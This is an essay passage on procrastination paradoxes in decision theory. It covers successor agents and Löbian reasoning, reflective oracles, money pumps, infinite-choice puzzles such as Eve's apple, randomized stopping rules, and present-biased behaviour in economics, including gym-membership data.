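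Christiano's example in *Working hurts less than procrastinating, we fear the twinge of starting* was a computer program that never stops, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. For any particular time, Peano arithmetic can prove that the program is still running, but it has models in which the program stops at a nonstandard time. He suggested that the deferring agent is like someone who believes in a future time when they will work, but who can never reach it by letting the days pass one at a time.

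A stronger theory does not remove the problem. Christiano mentioned that ZFC leads to less intuitive versions of the same behavior. In ZFC, one can define the natural numbers so that any two collections meeting the definition have the same structure. But as the 2024 post explains, if ZFC is consistent, it also has nonstandard models, and the collection that meets the definition in one of those models may include nonstandard numbers.

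### The same result without proofs

The agents can also procrastinate without using formal proofs. Suppose they consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Such questions can be circular, as they were for Askell's rebel, Bob, who acts only if the prediction gives him less than a 50% chance of acting. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers "likely" half the time and "unlikely" the other half, Bob acts half the time, and the answers are consistent.

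Each agent now asks how likely it is that someone after it will press. If the probability is below 1, the agent must press. If it is exactly 1, the agent may press or not. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or someone after it presses were below 1. The probability that someone after agent 5 presses cannot be higher, so it would also be below 1. Agent 5 would then have to press, which contradicts the supposition. The oracle therefore has to treat it as certain that agent 5 or someone after it presses. The same goes for every other agent.

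But once a later press is certain, no agent has to press. The oracle's answers remain consistent even if no agent ever does, because it is certain that agent 5 or a later agent will press only because it is certain that agent 6 or a later agent will, and so on without end. The answers would also be consistent if every agent pressed. So these agents may procrastinate but do not have to, whereas the agents in the original version must leave the button alone as soon as they find their proof.

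Systems other than oracles can also have this weakness. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system that Christiano and his colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. It turned out to have almost the same paradox.

### Betting on someday

The painter's beliefs have the same form as the oracle's answers. It gives a probability of 1 to painting someday, but a probability of 0 to painting on each particular day. This violates countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability. According to the axiom, if no two events in an endless list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Here the events are that the painter first paints on day 1, that it first paints on day 2, and so on. Their probabilities add up to 0, but the painter gives a probability of 1 to painting someday.

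The painter satisfies a weaker axiom, finite additivity, which applies the same rule only to finite lists. For example, the painter gives a probability of 0 to painting in the first million days and 1 to painting after that.

This matters for the pumper because any real series of trades is finite. Suppose he offers a ticket that pays $1 if the agent ever paints, and tickets that each pay $1 if it first paints on a particular day. The agent thinks the "someday" ticket is worth $1 and the others are worth nothing, and it will buy or sell at those prices. Any finite set of these tickets covers particular days only up to some last day. If the agent first paints on the day after that, the "someday" ticket pays exactly its price, the others pay nothing, and everyone breaks even. So the pumper cannot make a Dutch book from finitely many of these tickets. He faces the same difficulty as someone trying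 to derive a contradiction from finitely many claims about c.

He could do it with infinitely many tickets. The agent pays him 80 cents for the "someday" ticket. For every day, it also sells him a ticket that pays him $1 if it first paints on that day. It thinks these tickets are worthless, so it accepts 5 cents for the first, 2.5 cents for the second, and so on, with the price halving each time, for a total of 10 cents. If the agent ever paints, it collects $1 on the "someday" ticket and pays $1 on the ticket for that day. If it never paints, nobody collects anything. Either way, it loses 70 cents.

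If the pumper left out all the tickets after day 1,000, the agent could paint on day 1,001 and keep its dollar. He also couldn't combine the daily tickets into one contract that pays $1 on whatever day the agent first paints, because that contract is the same as the "someday" ticket, and the agent would want $1 for it. To exploit the agent this way, the pumper has to get it to price infinitely many tickets separately and then trade all of them.

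Christiano was therefore right that nobody can turn these beliefs into a guaranteed loss with finitely many bets. But a pumper who has worked out that the agent will never paint can still make money, though his profit is not guaranteed. If the agent does not discount money, it will pay $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if it ever paints. He can sell it 100 such tickets and keep the $900. The agent never finds out that it has lost, because a bet on "someday" does not fail on any particular day. A prepaid contract for tomorrow's work at least gives the agent some evidence against its forecast each morning.

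He could still lose money. If the agent painted the house tomorrow, it would collect $1,000 and he would be $100 out of pocket. His profit depends on calculating further ahead than the agent, so it raises the same question of unfair advantage as the prepaid contract. Similarly, the agent wastes the daily permit fee only if it never paints. Neither scheme is a Dutch book, but both take money from an agent whose procedure leads it to wait forever.

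A bet that the agent will never paint is easier to settle, because a single day of painting shows that the agent has lost. This difference also affects which successors an agent can safely trust. Fallenstein constructs an infinite series of theories in which each proves the next one consistent and, provided ZFC is consistent, all of them are sound. Theory number n consists of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n + 1 is consistent. Whether a given number encodes such a proof can be checked mechanically, so Peano arithmetic can prove the answer for each number separately, although it cannot prove that no number encodes one.

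An agent that uses theory n can trust its successor's conclusions about what will never happen, because theory n proves that theory n + 1 is consistent. This is enough for goals such as never destroying the world. Suppose theory n + 1 proved that something will never happen, and this was false. Then it would happen at some particular time, and simple arithmetic could verify this (assuming that one can calculate what happens at each time), so theory n + 1 would contain a contradiction. Consistency doesn't justify the same trust in conclusions about what will happen someday. If nobody ever presses the button, no calculation of what happens at a particular time would contradict the claim that someone eventually will.

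### Chains that must end

The reasoning works if the row of agents has a last member. The last agent presses the button because there is no later agent to rely on. Each earlier agent can prove that a later one will press, so it leaves the button alone. The button gets pressed, and every agent gets a utility of 1.

The agents need a guarantee that every chain of postponements will end, but they don't need a fixed final date. Mathematicians call an ordering with this property well-founded. The painter might allow itself seven postponements and count down from seven. It might even wait until tomorrow to choose the number. Nobody could then say today how long the job will wait, but the number chosen would still be finite. The painter must not grant itself another seven postponements whenever it reaches zero, because then the chain might never end.

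Fallenstein and Soares discuss a countdown of this kind for theories. They start with ZFC as theory 0 and build each new theory by adding axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent with theory 7 can trust a successor with theory 6, and so on down to theory 0. This works well for the button, because after at most seven postponements an agent has only ZFC and presses the button. They find the countdown less satisfactory for a machine that rewrites itself, because after seven rewrites the machine could not justify another in this way.

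A paradox about endless rows of agents can matter even though people's lives are finite. A person sees immediately that someone has to press the button for it to do any good, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete. An agent can also have a last day without knowing which day it is. It might then assume every morning that there will be another, and so leave the button unpressed on its last day. But if it takes this danger into account, it has a reason to press now. If there is a 1% chance at each step that there will be no next step, leaving the button to a successor is worth at most 0.99, while pressing it is worth 1.

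### When delay costs something

Discounting has a similar effect. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.99, even an agent certain that its successor will press does better by pressing now. Discounting also makes a press "someday" worthless to an agent that has ruled out a press at each particular step, so a painter that discounted the value of the house would not pay for the permit.

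Fallenstein and Soares use this to show how a machine could justify an endless series of rewrites. They compare two plans by the total discounted reward each will earn. The rewards after a late enough step add up to almost nothing, so assuming that the new plan earns the maximum reward from then on barely changes its total. The new plan then counts as at least as good as the old one if, at every step, the old plan's total so far is no more than the new plan's total so far plus the maximum reward for all later steps. This is a claim that something will never happen, so with theories like Fallenstein's, the machine can safely trust a successor that proves it.

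This kind of discounting works only for agents that care less about what happens later. Someone might think that a flourishing civilization that lasts forever is much better than one that flourishes for a very long time and then dies, however long that time is. Such discounting conflicts with that view, because it makes the difference between the two arbitrarily small if the end comes late enough. In the original paradox, a press also counts for as much after a billion steps as after one. Discounting changes the agents' preferences, and does not help an agent that cares about all dates equally to reason correctly.

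### Successors that press at random

Another proposal is to let the successors act with some randomness, so that each presses the button with a probability of at least e, independently of the others. The chance that none of the first n successors presses it is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Someone therefore presses it eventually with probability 1, after at most 1/e steps on average. If e is 0.01, this takes at most 100 steps on average, and the chance that nobody has pressed it after 500 steps is below 1%.

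Even if every successor has some chance of pressing, there may be a substantial chance that nobody ever does. If the first presses with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on, there is a 50% chance that nobody ever presses. It also matters whether the successors' choices are independent. If each successor had a 1% chance of pressing, but a single random event at the start decided whether all of them pressed or none did, there would be a 99% chance that nobody ever pressed.

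If each successor has at least some fixed positive chance of pressing the button, independently of the others, the first agent's belief that one of them will press it is true. The probabilities for particular days are no longer all 0, and they add up to 1, as countable additivity requires. But the successors' proofs are no more reliable than before, and an agent that relies on them is right only because some successor will eventually press by chance. The randomness also gives the agent no further reason to press the button itself. If delay doesn't reduce the payoff, pressing is worth 1, and so is leaving the button to an endless series of successors who press at random.

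The pumper, though, can no longer profit from "someday". If the painter has a 1% chance of painting each day and the pumper sells it a $10 "someday" ticket for $9, he will almost certainly have to pay out eventually. He can still exploit a painter that has the wrong probability for tomorrow. If it thinks each day that it has a 90% chance of painting the next day, it will keep paying $9 for a contract that pays $10 if it does. On average it buys 100 contracts to get one that pays, and loses $890. Randomness protects the painter from the "someday" ticket by making it almost certain to paint eventually, as it believes it will. In Clippy's trades with the painting tools, randomness helped the pumper, because he needed the agent to keep changing its mind.

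A comment in a 2015 online discussion gave a different argument for randomness. The discussion was about a planning model in which agents choose at random but favor better actions, with each action's probability proportional to a starting weight times an exponential function of its expected utility. When someone asked how the model would handle the procrastination paradox, a commenter replied that the successor always has some chance of not pressing, so pressing will be worthwhile at some point, depending on how much one values a later press. On this view, randomness helps by making successors less reliable, which gives the present agent a reason to act.

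With only one successor, this is clearly right, because if the successor presses half the time, leaving the button to it is worth 0.5 and pressing is worth 1. But if the successors go on forever and pressing later is worth just as much, any one of them can fail to press because another will press later. In the model, an agent that values its two options equally and gives them equal starting weights presses half the time. Someone therefore presses after two steps on average, although no agent has a reason to press rather than leave the button to the next.

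The reply is stronger when delay makes pressing less valuable. Suppose a press is worth $100 now and loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. Leaving the button to a successor that is sure to press is worth $99. If each successor tosses a fair coin to decide, leaving it is worth about $98.02, and if each has only a 1% chance of pressing, about $49.75. If pressing also takes effort equivalent to $1.50, and each agent counts only its own effort, pressing now is worth $98.50. The agent would then leave the button to a successor that was sure to press, but would press the button itself if its successors were tossing coins.

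## A reward that grows for as long as one waits

In the procrastination paradox, an agent gains nothing by leaving the button to a successor. Suppose instead that a single immortal agent has a button that it can press only once. It gets t dollars if it presses after t steps, and nothing if it never presses. It cares equally about money at all dates. At step 5 it can press for $5 or wait one more step and press for $6, and the same comparison favors waiting at every other step. An agent that always waits gets nothing, the same as if it had pressed at step 0 and less than if it had pressed at any later step.

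The philosopher John Pollock posed this problem in 1983 with a bottle of wine, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his version. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it. The wine would always be better a day later, so an owner who keeps waiting for that reason never drinks it.

The reward can also keep growing while staying below a fixed limit. An example is the house painter who values the finished house equally at every date but discounts the effort. Seen from today, painting in n days is worth 3,000 − 2,000 × 0.99ⁿ dollars, which rises towards $3,000 as n grows but never reaches it.

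### No best date to foresee

Foresight can stop the agent from waiting forever, but it doesn't settle when the agent should press. Suppose that at step 5 the agent correctly predicts that it would never press later. Waiting is then worth nothing, so it should take the $5. But if it will also choose well at step 6, it should wait, because it could press then and get at least $6. The same argument applies at every step, so an agent that always follows it never presses.

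A plan to press at step 5 has the same problem. If the agent would wait forever after missing step 5, it is right to press at step 5, but only because it would choose badly at step 6. If it would press at step 6, it should not press at step 5. No plan, fixed or random, has the agent make its best choice at every step it could reach, assuming it correctly predicts what the plan would have it do later.

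In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life rises towards a limit, they can recommend choosing a very long life, whose value comes close to the limit. If the value rises without limit, they think one can only rank the choices. Two years is better than one, and three is better still, but no answer is the right one.

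Their advice would help the painter if the date could be fixed permanently. Today, painting in 1,000 days is worth within nine cents of $3,000. But when that day comes, painting at once is worth only $1,000, and waiting another 1,000 days is again worth almost $3,000.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) adopts a rule for choices that have no best option. It permits any option whose expected value is within a tiny distance of the limit or, if there is no limit, is large enough. If the agent with the button could commit itself to pressing at a particular step, and "large enough" meant a million dollars, the rule would permit any step from 1,000,000 onwards. An agent that cannot commit itself has only two options at each step, pressing and waiting. If it expects to press at the next step, waiting is better, so the rule does not apply.

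### When an exponential discounter waits

Suppose now that the agent discounts exponentially, by a factor of d per step. Waiting one more step is better only if the next reward times d is greater than the present reward, so the reward must grow by a factor of more than 1/d. If d is 0.99, it must grow by more than about 1.01% per step. The agent therefore takes a constant reward at once. Clippy's factor k does not change this, because it only restates the discount rate.

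With the button that pays t dollars, such an agent waits for a while. The step from $50 to $51 raises the reward by 2%, which is worth waiting for. The step from $99 to $100 raises it by a factor of exactly 1/0.99, so the agent is indifferent between pressing at step 99 and at step 100, each of which is worth about $36.60 at step 0. After that, the reward grows too slowly to be worth waiting for. This agent can therefore foresee a best time to press, and because exponential discounting never reverses a preference, it will still want to press when that time comes.

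The problem returns if the reward keeps growing faster than the agent discounts it. Suppose a $100 prize grows by 2% per step. Each step of waiting multiplies its present value by 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098. Taking the prize after 100 steps is worth about $265 at step 0, but waiting one more step is always worth more, so there is no best time to take it.

### Eve and the apple

Arntzenius and his coauthors use a different puzzle to argue that an agent may need to bind itself, that is, commit irrevocably to a plan. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, while losing the Garden is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces,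 taking the first makes her better off by 1/2, and similar reasoning applies to every piece. But if she takes them all, she gains 1 and loses 10, for a total of −9.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve should reject Satan's reasoning if she must decide about all the pieces at once. Whatever else she does, taking a given piece is better than refusing it, so taking it is a dominant option. If there were finitely many possible combinations of choices, one of them would have to be best, and it would include every dominant option. But Eve has infinitely many combinations and none of them is best, so she is not obliged to include every dominant option and can simply take a million pieces.

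If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, Eve could bind herself at the start to take the first million and no more. No number of pieces is best, but many are good. If she cannot bind herself, and is sure that taking or refusing one piece will not affect what she does about the others, Arntzenius and his coauthors conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. A resolution to stop after a million would not help, because she would have just as good a reason to take the next piece when it came. They regard her as perfectly rational and blame her loss on her inability to bind herself. People usually want to bind themselves because they expect their values to change, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens, but Eve's values stay the same throughout.

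Meacham considers whether the ability to bind oneself would be extra willpower or an extra option, such as handing the decision to a machine. He argues that only the extra option fits the argument, because an agent that always follows standard decision theory cannot use willpower to keep to a plan that the theory requires it to abandon. He also rejects the principle he finds behind the argument, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He thinks it has the same kind of flaw as an earlier principle that discounts bad results for agents who cannot leave their choice to chance.

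Randomness in her later choices would hurt Eve. Suppose she refuses the first piece because she is confident that doing so would lead her to refuse all the others. Jamie Dreier pointed out that this works only if the connection is extremely reliable. If there is even a one in ten million chance that she will take each later piece, independently of the others, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many and be expelled from the Garden. The same small chance of pressing at each step would help an agent that otherwise never pressed its button, because one press is enough to secure a reward.

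In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". They think he was irrational if he could have formed an intention to say "1" and didn't. He could also have won the prize with probability 1 by tossing a coin each time.

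### Does the apple discredit money pumps?

Eve's preferences seem reasonable, yet she ends up with an avoidable loss. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) argue in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that someone could money-pump agents like her, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine several possible solutions, including binding, and conclude that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

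Gustafsson replies with a case in which the offers end as soon as the agent refuses one. Each offer gives it more money, but if it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay extra. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, it would foresee that accepting leads to a loss and refusing does not, so it should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson presents this as an answer to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne because his agent needs neither a way to bind itself nor any influence over its later choices.

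His proof covers the button, because pressing it ends the series, but not the apple, because Satan can offer Eve the next piece even if she refuses this one. If she foresees that she will take all the later pieces anyway, refusing the first only leaves her with less apple. So an agent that cannot bind itself can still escape Gustafsson's pump, but Eve may be unable to escape hers.

Gustafsson tentatively suggests that his agent should walk away with what it started with. It could plan to stop after some huge number of offers, but when it got there, it would see that the number was arbitrary and want to go on. He accepts that the agent therefore gives up a sure gain. In his view, the sign of irrationality in a money-pump argument is being exploitable, and missing a gain is not the same as being exploited.

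### Stopping at random

An agent that treats every step alike and never randomizes will either press the button that pays t dollars immediately, at step 0, or wait forever, and it gets nothing either way. It does better if it presses with probability p at every step. Call its expected reward E. With probability p it presses at once and gets nothing. Otherwise it moves on to step 1, where it faces the same situation with every reward $1 higher, so it can expect 1 + E. Therefore E = (1 − p)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − p)/p.

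If p is 0.1, the expected reward is $9. If p is 0.01, it is $99, and if p is 0.001, it is $999. The expected reward keeps growing as p approaches 0, and because there is no smallest number above 0, there is no best p. But if p is exactly 0, the agent never presses and gets nothing, which is worse than the expected reward for any p between 0 and 1. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this kind of sudden drop a discontinuity at infinity.

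Pressing at random and pressing at a fixed step both ensure, with probability 1, that the agent eventually presses. An agent that always presses at step 99 gets $99 for certain. Pressing with probability p = 0.01 at each step also yields $99 on average, but about half the time the agent gets $68 or less. The advantage of the random rule is that the agent doesn't have to count steps or remember a plan.

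The agent may not follow the random rule, though. Suppose p is 0.01 and the draw at step t comes up "press". Pressing is worth t dollars, but if the agent ignores the draw, waits a step and then returns to the rule, it can expect t + 100 dollars. It therefore has a reason to ignore every draw that would end the wait. Gustafsson sees the same difficulty in his own case. He thinks an agent that can randomize might refuse each offer with some very small probability, but warns that it may be tempted to roll the dice again.

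A random rule with an infinite expected reward makes the temptation worse. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and, if this takes n tosses, commits to pressing at step 2ⁿ. It has a 1/2 chance of getting $2, a 1/4 chance of getting $4, a 1/8 chance of getting $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected reward, so the total is infinite, although the agent is almost certain to stop. Even this rule is not the best, because pressing one step later would pay $1 more however the coin fell. Whatever step the coin selects, the agent would rather start tossing again, because pressing at that step pays a finite amount and a new series of tosses has an infinite expected reward.

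### A fee for every delay

Suppose a bank pays the reward for pressing the button, and a pumper can switch the button off. As with the house painter's permit, the agent has to pay him 10 cents for each further step of delay. Waiting adds $1 to the reward, so the agent pays. Arntzenius and his coauthors describe a similar bargain in which a man in Purgatory earns two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. He accepts the offer every evening and never leaves Hell. They say his mistake is that he doesn't consider which offers he will accept later.

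Paying the fee can be profitable. An agent that presses at step 1,000 has paid $100 and collects $1,000. If it stops at random with p = 0.01, it pays $9.90 and collects $99 on average. The pumper could charge as much as 99 cents per delay and take almost all the gain. But the agent will not pay more than $1 to add $1 to its reward, so if it eventually presses, it cannot end up with less than it would have had by pressing at step 0. Only an agent that never presses loses money. If the pumper had to pay the reward himself, he would also need to be sure that the agent would never press, because otherwise he could collect $100 in fees and then owe $1,000.

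Even an agent that waits whenever it can may be hard to exploit with a constant fee. If it has $100 and cannot borrow, it runs out of money after 1,000 delays. It then has to press, which it would never have had to do without the fee, and it collects $1,000.

The pumper can avoid this by lowering the fee. Suppose he charges 50 cents for the first delay and reduces the fee by 0.5% each time, accepting fractions of a cent. The fees add up to less than $100 however long the agent waits, so it can always afford one more delay. After 1,000 delays it has paid him about $99.33, and it still hasn't pressed a button that would pay it $1,000.

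## A present-biased person with a task and no deadline

The economist George Akerlof once took more than eight months to post a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz. In a 1991 paper, *Procrastination and Obedience*, quoted in The New Yorker, he wrote that each morning he "decided that the next morning would be the day" to send it. He finally sent it when another friend was shipping some things to the United States, shortly before Akerlof went home himself. He had meant to send the box all along, but effort today bothered him more than the same effort tomorrow, whereas the owner of EverBetter Wine was waiting for the wine to improve.

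Economists usually call this present bias. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) had already explained that people who foresee a change in their preferences can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. In Akerlof's model, people do not foresee the change, so a small reluctance each morning can add up to a delay of months.

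### A report due in four weeks

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares people who foresee their own delays with people who do not. In its main example, someone has four weeks to write a report and must miss a Saturday film to do it. The films get better each week, so the report costs 3 in week 1, 5 in week 2, 8 in week 3 and 13 in week 4. The reward comes later and is the same whichever week the person picks, so only the costs affect the decision. The person gives future costs half the weight of present ones (beta is 1/2) and does no other discounting.

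| Deciding in | Cost of week 1 | Cost of week 2 | Cost of week 3 | Cost of week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | | | 8 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | | | | 13 |

An unbiased person counts every cost in full and writes the report in week 1, when it costs 3.

A naive person expects to carry out today's plan. In week 1, week 2 seems the best time to write the report, with a loss of 2.5, so the person goes to the film. In week 2, the loss would be 5 now and seems to be only 4 in week 3, so the person waits again. In week 3, the loss would be 8 now and seems to be only 6.5 in week 4, so the person waits once more and then has to write the report in week 4, at a loss of 13.

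A sophisticated person works backwards. In week 3 they would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean writing the report in week 4, which from week 2 seems to cost 6.5. Writing it in week 2 costs 5, so they would do it then. In week 1 they can see the film, because they know they will write the report the following week, which seems to cost only 2.5.

Judged from any week, the naive person's result is worse than writing the report in week 1. In week 1, writing it in week 4 seems to cost 6.5, compared with 3 for writing it immediately, and in every later week the person would rather have finished already. The naive person's false forecast causes this result, since the sophisticated person has the same conflict between earlier and later selves but avoids it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, a sophisticated person never ends up with a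 result that every self likes less than some alternative.

A small bias can do a lot of damage if the person repeats the same mistake. Suppose beta is 0.9, the deadline is a year away, and the cost of the job starts at 3 and rises by 10% a week. Each week, doing the job a week later seems to cost 0.9 × 1.1, or 99%, as much as doing it now. A naive person therefore waits until week 52, when the job costs about 387, while a sophisticated person does it in week 2, when it costs 3.30.

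Foresight can also make things worse. In another example, the same person has a coupon for one of the four films, and the numbers are now rewards. An unbiased person waits for the best film, worth 13. A naive person plans to do the same but gives in at week 3 and gets 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in at week 3 and so would rather go in week 2 than wait. Foreseeing that too, they go in week 1 and see the mediocre film, worth 3.

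### Cancelling a subscription

With a deadline, the sophisticated person can reason backward from the last week, but many tasks have no deadline. Suppose an agent wants to cancel a gym membership it no longer uses. It counts the effort of cancelling as a $6 cost, and each day of delay adds $2 to a bill it will pay later. Beta is again 1/2, and there is no other discounting.

Cancelling now costs $6 in effort. Cancelling in n days will cost the same $6 plus $2n in extra fees, but the agent counts future costs at half, so the total seems to be 3 + n dollars. A delay of one day seems to cost $4, two days $5 and three days $6. The agent would rather wait one or two days than cancel now, is indifferent between waiting three days and cancelling now, and would rather cancel now than wait four. It would also rather cancel now than never, because otherwise the fees would go on forever.

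Now suppose the agent follows a rule of taking the same action every day, and knows this. If the rule is to cancel, the agent expects to cancel tomorrow, so waiting seems to cost only $4 and it doesn't cancel today. If the rule is to wait, the agent expects never to cancel, so it cancels today. In both cases, the agent breaks the rule because it expects to follow it. This is much like Askell's rebel, Bob, who does the opposite of what people predict, although here the prediction is about later days.

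A naive agent never notices the problem. Every day it waits, because it expects to act like an unbiased person tomorrow and cancel then. After 100 days it has paid $200 to avoid $6 worth of effort.

### Cancelling with probability one third

The agent can stick to the same rule every day if the rule is random. Suppose it cancels with probability p each day, independently of other days. If it waits today, it will cancel after 1/p days on average, so waiting seems to cost 3 + 1/p dollars. When p is 1/3, the expected delay is three days and waiting seems to cost $6, the same as cancelling now. The agent is then indifferent between the two, so it is willing to follow the random rule.

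No other probability works. If p were 1/2, the expected delay would be two days and waiting would seem to cost $5, so the agent would wait for certain. If p were 1/4, waiting would seem to cost $7, so the agent would cancel for certain.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, give a general version of this result in a footnote. In their model, a task costs c on the day someone does it and brings a benefit of v on every later day. The benefit here is the $2 fee that the agent no longer has to pay. They also include an ordinary discount factor, d, so the whole stream of benefits is worth V = dv/(1 − d) on the day of the task, before applying beta. The agent is indifferent when

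βV − c = β(V − c) × pd/(1 − d + pd).

The left side is the value of doing the task now. The last fraction on the right is the average discount on a task that the agent will do at a random later date. As d approaches 1, the solution approaches p = βv/((1 − β)c), which is 1/3 with the numbers above. If d is 0.99, p is about 0.31. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that this is the only random solution for a sophisticated person, but have not proved it.

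When the reward kept growing, an agent that drew "press" had a reason to ignore the draw and wait. The random rule avoids that difficulty here because an agent that draws "cancel" is indifferent between canceling and waiting. But it also has no reason to obey the draw, so it would wait if someone offered it one cent to wait just that day.

The probability of cancelling must also come from a separate random draw each day, not from the agent's uncertainty about the output of a fixed procedure. Suppose the agent has a fixed procedure whose output it has not worked out, and it assigns probability one-third to "cancel" and two-thirds to "wait". The output will be the same every day, so waiting carries a two-thirds chance of paying fees forever, and the agent should cancel now.

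### Cancelling on every third day

In the main text of *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use a solution with no randomness, in which the agent follows a calendar of days to cancel and days to wait. They assume that an indifferent agent does the task, which with these numbers produces a three-day cycle.

Suppose the cancellation days on the calendar are 3, 6, 9 and so on. On day 1, waiting means cancelling in two days, which seems to cost $5, so the agent waits. On day 2, waiting seems to cost $4, so it waits again. On day 3, waiting means cancelling on day 6, which seems to cost $6, so it cancels. A calendar that starts on day 1 or day 2 works equally well, so the agent may cancel on day 1, 2 or 3, depending on which calendar it follows.

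The three calendars cost $6, $8 and $10 when counted without the bias. The random rule costs $10 on average, as much as the slowest calendar, because the agent pays for an average of two days of delay before it cancels. The agent also has about a 6% chance of still being a member after a week of draws, whereas with a calendar it always cancels by day 3.

But to follow a calendar, the agent must know what day it is, treat some days differently from others, and expect to keep to the same calendar. On day 3, the agent would much rather switch to a calendar that starts on day 4, because waiting one day seems to cost only $4. If it thinks it can switch, it will switch every day and never cancel. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this by requiring people's beliefs about a given future day to stay the same over time. Someone who waits on day 1 because they expect to act on day 2 cannot form a new belief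 on day 2 that they will act on day 3, and wait again for that reason. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* similarly notes that people with changing tastes can be vulnerable to Dutch books, and that assuming they do not revise their plan over time can reduce this vulnerability.

Even a distant deadline would determine which calendar the agent follows. If it has to cancel by day 30, it can reason backward and find that it would cancel on day 27 if it had not already done so, and likewise on day 24 and so on, back to day 3. If the deadline were day 31, it would cancel on day 1, and if it were day 32, on day 2. This reasoning rules out the random rule, because on each day the agent either strictly prefers to wait or has a definite date to compare with today. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore use their solutions without a deadline to represent a long but finite series of days, and leave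 out random rules.

The random rule does not seem to be Pareto-efficient on their definition, although they say it is. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other plan is at least as good for every day's self and better for one of them. Cancelling today is just as good for today's self, which is indifferent, and better for tomorrow's self, which would otherwise have a two-thirds chance of still having the job to do. But they are right that the loss is limited. With either solution, a sophisticated agent expects to pay less than $6 in fees before it cancels, whatever daily fee the gym sets. A naive agent will pay any daily fee below $6 forever.

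### People who foresee only part of the problem

O'Donoghue and Rabin also model partly naive people, who know they will be biased later but underestimate how much. Suppose the agent's beta is 0.5 but it believes that its later selves will have a beta of 0.6. Those selves would be willing to cancel every second day, so the agent expects waiting to delay the cancellation by at most two days. That delay seems to cost at most $5, which is less than $6, so the agent waits every day and never cancels. If it believed that its later beta would be 0.55, it would expect a three-day cycle and would cancel on its day in that cycle.

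With the random rule, any overestimate of its future self-control makes the agent wait forever, whereas a small overestimate does no harm with the calendar. O'Donoghue and Rabin point this out in another footnote, although they do not find these random strategies particularly realistic. Suppose the agent expects its later beta to be 0.51. It thinks its later selves will cancel with a probability of about 0.35 a day, because that would make them indifferent between cancelling and waiting. The expected delay is about 2.88 days, so waiting seems to cost about $5.88. The agent strictly prefers to wait, and it will have the same preference tomorrow.

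Adding a better option can also keep a naive agent from doing anything. Suppose it can switch to a cheaper membership with $1 of effort and save $1.50 a day. If this were its only option, it would switch at once, because waiting a day would seem to cost $1.25, more than the $1 of switching now. But if it can also cancel, it plans to do that tomorrow. Switching today would then save only one day's $1.50, which is worth 75 cents to it now, less than the $1 of effort, so it does neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone with $10,000 in retirement savings in an account that pays 1%. If they knew of nothing better, they might move it to an account that pays 6%. But they might leave it where it is for years if they keep planning to look for one that pays 6.2%.

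These agents never learn from their failed plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that a person who repeatedly fails to carry out a plan may eventually realize that planning is futile and do the task, but they suspect that in practice people learn slowly and do not apply the lesson to other tasks.

### What gym members pay

The gym collects the naive agent's $2 a day, so it profits from the agent's mistake without offering a series of complicated trades. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), looked for mistakes like this in the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. The records covered up to four years from April 1997 and included every payment and visit. Staff swiped each member's card while the member was exercising, so the attendance data were unusually accurate.

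At the two larger clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or a monthly membership for $70 to $85 without a subsidy. The monthly membership renewed automatically until they cancelled in person or in writing. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Almost nine in ten members started with the monthly contract.

The main result concerns 866 monthly members whose employers did not subsidize their memberships. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, which works out to $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 a visit with the pass. About 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who had joined by September 1997, the average member lost $614 of the $1,423 they paid over the whole membership. When DellaVigna and Malmendier included subsidized members, the price per visit fell to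 $10.35, so the large overpayment applies to members who paid the full fee.

Members were also slow to cancel. Unsubsidized members who had paid no joining fee, and so had little to lose by leaving, let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, and paid $187 for that time. One in five waited at least four months.

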